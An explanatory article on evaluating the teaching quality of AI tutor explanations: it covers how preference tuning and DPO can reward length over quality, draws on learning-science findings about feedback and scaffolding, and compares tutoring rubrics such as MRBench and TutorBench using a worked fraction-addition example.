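# Measuring the Teaching Quality of AI Explanations and Correcting for Length Bias in Preference Tuning

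## Background on AI explanations, preference tuning and length

An educational assistant is a language model that answers students' questions and explains ideas to them, usually in a chat window. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*. They found that the most common use of AI in preparing assessed work was asking an assistant to explain a concept, which 61% of the students had done.

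Developers shape these assistants partly by preference tuning, which trains a model to produce the responses that raters prefer. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. They often pick the longer one, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes only because it is longer. Training on these choices can therefore make an assistant write more without teaching any better.

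*LearnLM* (2024), Google's report on adapting its Gemini models for education, says that current AI systems present information by default, whereas a human tutor tries to engage the learner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutoring systems built on language models, divides the tutor's work into two steps. The tutor first estimates what the student knows, then chooses an action, such as holding back the answer, asking a guiding question or pointing out a mistake. A model trained only to be correct will usually give the full solution. This provides no scaffolding, which is educators' term for support that lets a learner take the next step without having it done for them.

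### Two explanations of one mistake

Suppose a student writes 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12. The student has added the numerators to get 4 and the denominators to get 12. The correct sum is 7/8, and 4/12 could not have been right in any case, since it equals one third and the student started with three quarters. Explanation A is 47 words long:

> You added the tops and the bottoms separately. But quarters and eighths are different-sized pieces, so you can't count them together yet. If you cut each quarter into two eighths, 3/4 becomes 6/8. Both fractions are now in eighths, so what do you get when you add 6/8 and 1/8?

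It names the error, shows one step and asks for the next.

Explanation B is about 250 words long. It opens with thanks to the student for showing the working, states the rule that denominators must match, and lists the multiples of 4 and of 8 to find a common denominator. It then rewrites 3/4 as 6/8, adds to get 7/8, and checks the result in decimals (0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875). It closes with general advice to estimate before calculating, set the work out neatly, and practise a little every day. B is correct and solves the whole problem, so the student has nothing left to do.

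### Why training relies on comparisons

For some tasks, a program can supply the training signal by checking the answer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides modern post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from bulk text, into three parts: imitating example answers, preference tuning, and training against such checks. Answer checks work poorly for explanations. A program that looked for "7/8" would pass B and fail A, because A deliberately leaves the last step to the student.

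A different drawback of imitation is that somebody has to write the examples. Lambert argues that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. A teacher without time to write a thousand example explanations could still judge a thousand pairs of explanations.

The method took its present form in work on robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy to recognise. They showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. The average comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a new behaviour. They asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains,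 and they were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

That efficiency only partly carries over to teaching. A rater can see at a glance whether a robot has fallen over, but to compare explanations A and B, the rater must read about 300 words and imagine how a confused student would interpret them.

The resulting data also contains little detail. Some developers let raters say how strongly they prefer a response, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. A slight preference for B is then recorded the same way as a judgment that A is useless. Both responses in a pair can also be wrong, and one is still recorded as preferred.

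### From comparisons to a tuned model

The classic procedure starts from a model that can already follow instructions and has three steps.

**Collecting pairs.** The developer draws two responses from the model for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Each record in the preference data holds the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ ("w" for "win", "l" for "lose"). The instructions to raters matter because raters could otherwise interpret "better" in different ways. *LearnLM* began each conversation with a different description of the desired teaching behaviour and asked raters to judge how closely each response followed it. Tuning on these judgements worked significantly better than imitation alone, which *LearnLM* attributes to the subtle distinctions they capture.

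**Fitting a reward model.** A rater cannot sit beside the model through millions of training examples, so the developer trains a second model to predict the rater's choices. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

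The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as a response to prompt $x$. The score, or reward, of a response is $r(x,y)$, written $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two responses. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

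If A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.8, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward of 1.8 means nothing without another reward to compare it with. Scores of 101.0 and 101.8 would give the same prediction.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters, written $\phi$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, this means minimising

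$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the preference data and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. With the scores above, a record in which the rater chose B costs 0.37. A record in which the rater chose A costs 1.17, and training on it pushes A's score up and B's down. The loss contains no term for the rater's reasons. Accuracy, warmth, tidy formatting and sheer bulk all go into the same number, in whatever proportions best predict the choices.

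**Optimising the policy.** The language model under training is known as the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. The developer now adjusts it to earn high rewards, while charging it for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

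Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and equals zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

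The size of $\beta$ matters a good deal for length. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and B's reward is higher by 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy produces B about 2.2 times as often as A, which is just the raters' own split of 69 to 31. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000. The raters leaned towards B about two times in three, and the policy has all but stopped producing A.

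Real training does not reach this ideal, but small values of $\beta$ are normal. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The tuned models' answers were about twice as long on average, although the preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

#### Direct preference optimization and GRPO

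Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the second and third steps. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve the formula for the ideal policy for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no separate reward model. It needs only the ratio

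$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which compares how likely the policy now is to produce a response with how likely the starting model was. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The other symbols keep their meanings, and $\beta\log\rho(y)$ serves as the reward. At first the policy and the starting model are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every pair has the same loss. Each update then makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The pairs that the implied rewards currently rank in the wrong order have the most influence on the update. DPO is simpler than the three-step procedure and takes less compute. However, it does not protect against raters' habits, because it fits the same choices under the same Bradley–Terry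 assumption.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the explicit reward. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them all, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard algorithm, needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

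### Length bias and the justified preference for a fuller answer

Length bias is the part of a preference or score that depends on a response's length rather than its quality. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, defines it as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of quality. For example, a grader that marked down every explanation over 100 words would be biased toward shorter responses.

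A toy calculation shows how the bias could decide between A and B. Suppose the reward is $r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\lambda|y|$, where $q$ is quality, $|y|$ is the number of words and $\lambda$ is the reward for each extra word. Suppose also that A's quality is 0.2 higher than B's and that $\lambda$ is 0.005. B is about 200 words longer, which adds 1.0 to its reward relative to A's, so its total reward is 0.8 higher. A would win 55% of comparisons on quality alone, but B wins 69% when the length term is included.

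But a gap of 0.8 would look the same if $\lambda$ were zero and B were that much better. This central difficulty arises in real data. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of scoring by rubric (a written list of criteria) with scoring by preference, used pairs of outputs in which one was better by construction. Always choosing the longer output would have picked the better one in 99.3% of the human comparisons, while the human judges picked it in 66.9%. In data like these, a judge who favours longer outputs will mostly be favouring better ones. The paper warns that its own attempt to separate length from quality does not isolate length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an output to a new length may also change its quality.

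Treating every effect of length as an error therefore harms the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

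*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target. It tests reward models on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be made shorter or longer and stay correct, and requires that length not affect the reward when correctness is the same. It explicitly does not require neutrality about length everywhere. A tutor needs a stronger condition, because A and B are both correct but differ in how they help the student. Length should not affect the reward when pedagogical quality is the same, meaning how well the explanation helps this particular learner understand and later do the task unaided.

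That depends on the learner and the request. If the student had missed the lesson and asked for a full worked solution to revise from, B would be the better response, and its list of multiples might be the most useful part. But the thanks at the start and the advice about daily practice are verbosity, meaning words an editor could remove without loss to the learner. One rater may choose B for the list of multiples and another because it looks thorough, and the preference data record the same choice for both.

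## Deciding what an explanation should achieve

Explanation B would help a student studying a lesson they missed, while explanation A would help one who already knows most of the method. An assessor has no basis for ranking the two until they decide which student the explanation should serve.

Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin (2023) argue in *Different Goals Imply Different Methods* that people can often settle debates about the best teaching method by noticing that different learning goals require different knowledge and skills. The student who wrote 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12 may only want a correct answer for tonight's homework. The teacher may want the student to add fractions correctly next week without help, or to explain why the denominators have to match. If the AI just replied "7/8", it would meet the student's goal but probably do little for either of the teacher's goals.

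The choice of aim can also determine which teaching method appears better. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of more than 100 publications, describes an experiment by Phye and Sanders (1994) in which students working on verbal analogy problems received either general advice or the correct answers. Those who saw the answers did clearly better on a retention test, but the groups did not differ significantly on a transfer test, which used new tasks. An assessor who ran only the retention test would have concluded that giving the answers was better teaching.

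Developers who ask for a "helpful" model still have to decide what its explanations should achieve. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, an earlier Google report on adapting Gemini for tutoring, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) point out that helpfulness in the usual sense may work against learning, because students can get their homework done for them and gain an illusion of mastery. They also could not find an agreed list of good teaching practices to aim for, and one synthesis had drawn thirty separate principles from only nine sources.

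### Why correct explanations often fail

A worked example is an expert's solution to a problem, set out for a learner to study (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000, *Learning from Examples*). Across 21 experiments on learning from such examples, adding an explanation helped only minimally. The explanations helped more with concepts than with procedures, and they did not reliably beat other methods, such as asking learners to explain the example to themselves. An explanation probably helps a stuck student more than these results suggest, because the learners in the experiments already had a complete solution. Still, the results show that we can't assume a clear and correct explanation will usually teach something.

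Some explanations fail because the explainer misjudges what the learner already knows. Kulgemeyer, a researcher in physics education, argues that explanations can work in science teaching when the explainer first diagnoses the learner's understanding and then adapts to it. The purpose of an explanation also changes as the learner progresses. According to The eLearning Coach, a course design website that draws on a 2008 review by Wittwer and Renkl, early explanations introduce new concepts, later ones correct misconceptions, and after that practice matters more than explanation. The answer 4/12 suggests a misconception. Explanation A addresses it immediately, while most of B introduces the topic again.

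It is less certain that targeting the student's exact error is worth the extra effort. Shute describes three studies of algebra teaching by Sleeman and colleagues (1989), in which human tutors either addressed the student's specific error or simply retaught the correct procedure. Both approaches worked better than no tutoring, but neither was more effective than the other. One earlier study had found an advantage for pointing out errors and showing their consequences, and another had found no difference. A's diagnosis is therefore a sensible feature, but an assessor should not treat it as proof that A teaches better.

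An explanation can also replace thinking that the learner needed to do. In one computer-based course built on solved problems, learners benefited from explaining the solutions to themselves, but extra explanations from the software helped only partly and sometimes did harm. According to Shute, a meta-analysis by Bangert-Drowns and colleagues (1991) similarly found that feedback can inhibit learning if students can see the answer before they have tried to recall it.

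#### Explaining to oneself

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain a text to themselves as they read it. According to Matuschak's research notes, the prompts came after every sentence, and a comparison group read the text twice to keep study time equal. The prompted students did better on recall and transfer. Chi and colleagues think explaining helps because it makes learners fit new information into their existing knowledge, which learning requires.

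Fourteen students is a small group, but later work found similar results. In one experiment, learners who answered self-explanation prompts scored higher on a 20-item test than learners who wrote notes. But the prompts direct effort to one part of the material and may draw it away from the rest, so the assistant has to ask about the right part.

Explanation A ends by asking the student to calculate 6/8 plus 1/8, not to explain anything. The question is still useful because a reply of "7/16" would show the assistant that the student continues to add the denominators. To prompt an explanation, the assistant could follow a correct answer with "Why does the 8 stay the same?"

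### Working memory and irrelevant detail

The psychologist John Sweller based cognitive load theory on the small capacity of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently thinking about. Intrinsic load is the demand that the idea being learned places on working memory. To follow A, the student must keep in mind that there are three quarters, that each makes two eighths, and that one more eighth has yet to be added. Extraneous load comes from everything else the student has to process. If the two loads together exceed the student's capacity, learning suffers.

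Under Richard Mayer's coherence principle, an explanation should leave out material that does not serve the learning goal, even if it is interesting. In an experiment by Harp and Mayer (1998), adding pictures and short anecdotes about lightning strikes to a lesson on how lightning forms lowered scores for recall and comprehension. Researchers call such additions seductive details.

Irrelevant material harms learning slightly on average. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students, which found that students who saw such material did worse. ACU's *Seductive details*, a summary for educators, rates that effect as small to moderate. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 177 effects from 50 studies, puts it at −0.16 standard deviations, with the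 largest effect on comprehension. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who saw the extra material would score at about the 44th percentile of those who did not. The same analysis finds that the harm occurs mainly through extraneous load, as Sweller's theory predicts.

These findings apply only loosely to explanation B. The experiments tested things like jokes, cat videos and background music, which compete for attention because they are interesting. B's advice to practise a little every day is unlikely to distract anyone, and many students will skip it. Its list of multiples may waste more of a student's time. Students don't need to search for a common denominator in this sum, because 8 is already a multiple of 4, but a student who doesn't know that will work through the whole list to find out.

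Friendly remarks are harder to judge. Shute recommends using praise sparingly, if at all, because it can shift learners' attention from the task to themselves. The educators whom Jurenka and colleagues interviewed wanted a tutor to be encouraging and to celebrate progress. An assistant can partly follow both recommendations by keeping its encouragement about the work. For instance, it can treat a mistake as a normal part of learning, which Shute also recommends. B's thanks for showing the working is also about the work, and it adds only a few words.

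### How elaborate feedback should be

A reply to a student's mistake is a form of feedback, and Shute's review covers the research on feedback. Shute says effective feedback combines verification, which tells the learner whether the answer is right, with elaboration, which gives cues towards a correct answer. Several meta-analyses found that feedback raised learning by about 0.40 to 0.80 standard deviations over control conditions, which would move an average student to between the 66th and 79th percentile of students without feedback.

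Kluger and DeNisi (1996) collected 607 effects of feedback on performance, and in more than a third of them performance fell. When feedback does help, the benefit appears to fade. Azevedo and Bernard (1995) found an average effect of 0.80 on immediate tests in computer-based teaching, but 0.35 on later tests. An assessor who cares about what the student can do unaided next week should expect an effect nearer 0.35.

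The evidence on whether more elaborate feedback helps students is mixed. Kulhavy and colleagues (1985) gave undergraduates a 2,400-word passage, 16 multiple-choice questions and one of four kinds of feedback. The simplest gave only the correct answer. The most complex added an explanation of why the chosen answer was wrong and a pointer to the relevant part of the passage. Students corrected fewer of their errors as the feedback grew more complex, and they learned less for the time they spent on it. But Schimmel (1983) found no significant relation across 15 experiments between the amount of information in feedback and its benefit. A review by Mason and Bruning (2001) concluded that more elaboration tended to improve understanding where complexity made a difference.

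Kulhavy's students had just read the passage, which may be why the correct answer was enough for them. A student who believes that you add denominators has no such passage to refer to. Shute suggests that the content of feedback may matter more than its complexity, and advises giving only enough information to help, in pieces small enough to use. Length is therefore a poor target, whether the aim is longer or shorter replies. A rule that rewarded short replies would favour a bare "7/8" over explanation A.

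### Novices and advanced learners

The right amount of support depends heavily on what the learner already knows. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that strong support reduces the load on working memory for people who know little about a subject, but can lose its value or even do harm for people who know more. Novices need someone else to organise the material, while more advanced learners have already organised it and must read through guidance that adds nothing.

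Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. With high support rather than low support, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations worse. If half of a test group were novices and half were advanced, the average effect of extra support would be about 0.04 standard deviations. An assessor who looked only at that average would conclude that support hardly mattered, even though it had a large benefit for the novices and a large drawback for the advanced learners.

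The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools, where many students first learn fractions. Prior knowledge and support both vary by degree, so the two figures do not give a cut-off at which an assistant should stop explaining. An explanation can also give high support without being long, since a short worked example can support a novice more than a long discussion.

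An assessor can tell little from a single wrong sum about what a student understands. The student who wrote 4/12 may have made a careless mistake, or may never have understood that 3/4 and 6/8 are the same amount. The assessor has to state which of these they assume, and the assistant needs a way to check that assumption.

### Telling and asking

Researchers who study tutoring software call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma" and regard it as a basic open problem. The case for telling is stronger than many descriptions of good tutoring suggest. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, review evidence that direct instruction works better than leaving students to discover things for themselves. Shute cites research in which novices learned more from being told what to correct than from hints. *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in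 Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Koedinger and colleagues, 2010) suggests that examples help because they may give novices the information they need to generalise more quickly.

Withholding help also slows students down. Corbett and Anderson (2001), whose experiment Shute describes, compared versions of a programming tutor. Students whose version gave feedback at every error and required an immediate correction finished the problems fastest, and they did as well on the tests as students who had more control over when they received feedback.

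The case for asking the student a question is that giving the answer can replace work the student would have done. A student who reads 7/8 in explanation B has no reason to add the eighths, and the assistant gets no evidence of whether the student could have. Both educators and learners told Jurenka and colleagues that they did not want a tutor to give too much away, and the learners said they took pride in doing things themselves. Hints only partly solve the problem. Shute advises against sequences of hints that always end in the correct answer, since a student can keep asking until it appears.

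Direct comparisons tend to favour a mixture. In three studies of tutoring software, students learned more efficiently with worked examples and the tutor than with the tutor alone. Together with earlier work, these results suggested that a middle level of help was best. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that learners who studied solutions containing mistakes learned more when they were given an explanation of the mistake, or prompted to explain it themselves, than when they were given neither. Timing can matter too. When one program predicted which students were getting stuck on logic problems and offered them unrequested hints, the students did better than a control group on the final test.

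A reasonable rule is for the assistant to tell students what they could not work out themselves and ask them for what they probably can. If the assistant misjudges what a student can work out, it can correct this on its next turn in the conversation, provided the student replies. Whether students do reply needs to be tested with real learners.

### When more words help

In Explanation A, the student reads that cutting each quarter into two eighths turns 3/4 into 6/8, but has to work out where the 6 came from. The three adults whom Jurenka and colleagues followed through an online programming course complained that they could not follow explanations that left out details or logical steps. They also wanted short messages that moved in small steps. A nine-word sentence supplies the missing step: "Three quarters, two eighths in each, makes six eighths."

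A student who still cannot follow needs more. The assistant could work through a different sum:

> To add 2/3 and 1/6, cut each third into two sixths. Two thirds make four sixths, so 2/3 becomes 4/6. Then 4/6 + 1/6 = 5/6.

This shows the whole method and leaves the student to solve their own problem. Both additions lengthen A from 47 words to about 80, and the longer version is better for a novice. A student who had only made a slip would find the extra 33 words a nuisance, and "Check the denominators" might be enough.

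The usefulness of B's decimal check also depends on the learner. It gives a student who is comfortable with decimals a second way to catch mistakes, but a student who is still struggling to turn quarters into eighths has to convert both fractions into decimals as well.

### A specification for the fraction problem

The specification below sets these choices for the running example, and an assessor can build scoring criteria from it. A meets the specification except for the missing step. B doesn't explain what the student did wrong or why it fails, and it contains no question.

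| | Specification |
|---|---|
| **Learner** | Can add fractions with the same denominator and knows that two eighths make a quarter, but adds the denominators when they differ |
| **Aim** | A week later, without help, can add a pair such as 2/5 + 3/10 and say why the pieces must be the same size |
| **Must contain** | The mistake; the reason it fails; every step from 3/4 to 6/8; a question that leaves the last addition to the student |
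| **May omit** | The answer 7/8; the list of multiples; the decimal check; thanks and general study advice |
| **Change course if** | The student does not know how many eighths make a quarter (add the worked example), or asks for a full solution to revise from (give one) |

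## Writing a rubric for explanation quality

The specification for the fraction problem lists what an explanation must contain. To score explanations with it, an assessor still has to write criteria, decide what counts as meeting each one, and choose how many points each is worth. For example, the aim "address the mistake" can become the criterion "states that the student added the numerators and the denominators separately", which a rater can check against the text.

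### Three designs

Some rubrics apply the same criteria to every conversation. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) judges a tutor's reply to a mistake in mathematics on eight dimensions. Raters decide whether the reply recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the final answer, gives correct and relevant guidance, makes the next step clear, fits what the student has said, sounds encouraging, and sounds human. Most dimensions are rated "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The paper also introduced MRBench, a set of 192 conversations that each stop at a student's mistake or confusion, with 1,596 replies from seven language models and human tutors.

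For mistake location, the rater decides whether the reply does "accurately point to a genuine mistake and its location". Explanation A gets a "yes" because it opens by telling the student that they added the tops and the bottoms separately. Explanation B gets a "no". Fixed dimensions make it easy to compare tutors across many conversations, but they don't show whether an explanation included the step this student was missing.

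A rubric can have separate criteria for each sample, as in *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 1,490 samples in six high-school science and mathematics subjects, covering three tasks: adapting an explanation to a student's follow-up question, giving feedback on a student's work, and offering hints. For each sample, a subject expert wrote a reference reply and then 3 to 39 pass/fail criteria based on it. In one biology sample, a student misunderstands how temperature relates to the fur colour of arctic foxes. The criteria require the reply to correct this and to guide the student towards other factors, such as day length.

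A critical criterion is worth 5 points and any other is worth 1. A few criteria describe something the reply should avoid, such as revealing the answer when the student needs a hint, and these cost 5 points. The score for a reply is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the reply does what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom line adds up only the points a reply could earn. The drawback of this design is cost. An expert has to write new criteria for every question, and students will ask an assistant many questions that no expert has seen.

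A rubric based on general teaching principles avoids that work. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team, uses 25 statements in five categories: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), stimulating curiosity, and adapting to the learner. An expert reads a whole conversation and rates each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." It applies to any subject, but each rater has to decide what "too quickly" means.

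### Agreement between raters and current scores

The TutorBench scores below come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page. Its newest dated entry is from March 2026, so it does not cover models released since then.

| | MRBench | TutorBench | LearnLM categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation** | Four annotators with computer science degrees tried the dimensions on eight conversations and found none missing or redundant | Experts with tutoring or professional experience in the subject wrote the criteria | Google developed the statements with outside specialists in teaching |
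| **Agreement** | Kappa of 0.65 in the trial and 0.71 in the main labelling | 0.75 on average between experts, on 250 samples | No figure accompanies the scores; about three experts judged each pair of conversations |
| **Scores** | Llama 3.1 405B: 77% for guidance, 74% for a clear next step | Muse Spark: 68.6%; GPT-5.4 Pro: 56.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 82% to 84% in all five categories |
| **Date** | Models from 2024 | March 2026 or later | May 2025 |

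The agreement figures are not on the same scale. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of ratings that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. TutorBench's 0.75 appears to be $p_o$, not corrected for chance. If experts passed about half of the criteria, $p_e$ would be about 0.5, and so would kappa. TutorBench's criteria are more specific than MRBench's dimensions, but these figures don't show that experts apply them more consistently.

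High agreement means that raters understood the criteria in similar ways, but high-scoring replies may still not teach more. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions leave out the effect on students' learning.

TutorBench scores are low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only samples on which at least three of five strong models scored below 50%. Newer models do not always score higher on the leaderboard, where Gemini 3.1 Pro has 53.0% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro has 55.7%.

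A rubric is more useful to a developer when a reply can score well on one criterion and badly on another. In MRBench, GPT-4 recognised the mistake in 94% of its replies but avoided revealing the answer in only 53%, so a developer would know what to fix. In contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's five LearnLM scores are within 2.4 percentage points of each other. The model may have been about equally good in all five areas, or the experts' overall impression of a conversation may have influenced all their answers.

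Two newer datasets cover abilities and faults that these rubrics mostly miss. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents KMP-Bench, a dataset for mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. It tests the tutor at different points in a long lesson, including turns where the tutor should set a challenge or offer practice, and also tests whether a model can write valid practice problems. Its results suggest that a model can be better at mathematics without being better at teaching it. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model, scored 58.3 on the dialogues, while the version its developers had specialised for mathematics scored 30.8, though it was better at writing practice problems.

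In *EduEVAL-DB*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) labelled 854 explanations for five faults: factual error, lack of depth, irrelevant material, the wrong level for the student, and ideological bias. Raters can therefore mark too little detail and too much material as separate problems. GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations while playing different kinds of teacher, such as an enthusiastic one who rambles and a concise one who leaves out essentials. The labels largely follow from the teacher role, although two expert teachers checked about 30% of them. All the model-written explanations are under 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, to stop length from influencing the evaluation. Even the rambling ones are far shorter than explanation B, so the dataset offers little practice at spotting B's faults.

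### Combining dimensions into one score

Training a model or choosing between two replies usually requires one number for each reply. Adding up the labels is simplest, but it produces many ties and counts a friendly tone as much as good guidance. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) therefore gave each MRBench dimension a weight. They chose the weights by reading dialogues and replies, as a starting point for comparison with human preferences.

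The best label on a dimension counts as 1, the middle label as 0.5 and the worst as 0. On the dimension for revealing the answer, a reply gets the middle label if the tutor gave the correct answer and the worst label if the tutor gave a wrong one. The score is $S=\sum_d w_d a_d$, where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$ and $a_d$ is the value of the reply's label on that dimension. The highest possible score is 4.55.

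In one example, a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the student answers 99. One reply reminds the student to multiply before adding, sets out the two steps and invites another try. The other reply is "Great try! What was your first step?" The reminder has the higher weighted sum, but the human annotators preferred the question.

| Dimension | Weight | Reminder | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
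| Locates the mistake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gives guidance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fits what the student said | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognises the mistake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Makes the next step clear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sounds human | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Encouraging tone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **4.55** | **4.55** | **3.30** |

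The whole gap of 1.25 comes from the two dimensions about the mistake. The annotators preferred the question because it provided scaffolding by making the student look back at their own work. MRBench has no separate dimension for this. Both replies get full marks for guidance, whether they set out the method or prompt the student to find it. A tutor who leaves the student to find the error also loses points for not pointing to it.

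The rubric needs another criterion to rank the question above the reminder. The reminder scores at least as high as the question on every existing dimension, so no set of positive weights can put the question ahead. If the other weights stay the same, a criterion that only the question meets would have to be worth more than 1.25, which is more than any existing dimension.

The label for locating the mistake is also doubtful here. Adding before multiplying would give 6 × 11 = 66, but the student wrote 99, so the student may have made some other mistake. Asking about the first step is a good way to find out.

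After a first round of comparisons, the annotators discussed their choices and agreed on a hierarchy of what matters in a reply, from most to least important:

1. It is factually correct, does not contradict what the student has said, and contains nothing irrelevant.
2. It shows, directly or indirectly, that there is a mistake and where it is.
3. It guides the student step by step with questions or hints, unless the conversation shows that this has already failed, in which case giving the solution is better.
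4. It addresses the student's central misunderstanding.
5. It does not reveal the final answer, although it may reveal the answer to a smaller step.
6. It is clear, and it connects what the student said to the next step.

The hierarchy helps explain the preference for the question. Both replies are correct, and asking about the first step at least hints that something went wrong. The question then does better on the third item because it leaves more of the thinking to the student.

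All four annotators compared the same 86 pairs of replies and reached a kappa of 0.72. On the 22 pairs whose weighted scores differed by more than 0.5, they agreed with each other every time and with the weighted ranking 88% of the time. On the 64 closer pairs, kappa fell to 0.62. A large gap in weighted score is therefore usually a good guide to which reply is better, though it failed in the example above.

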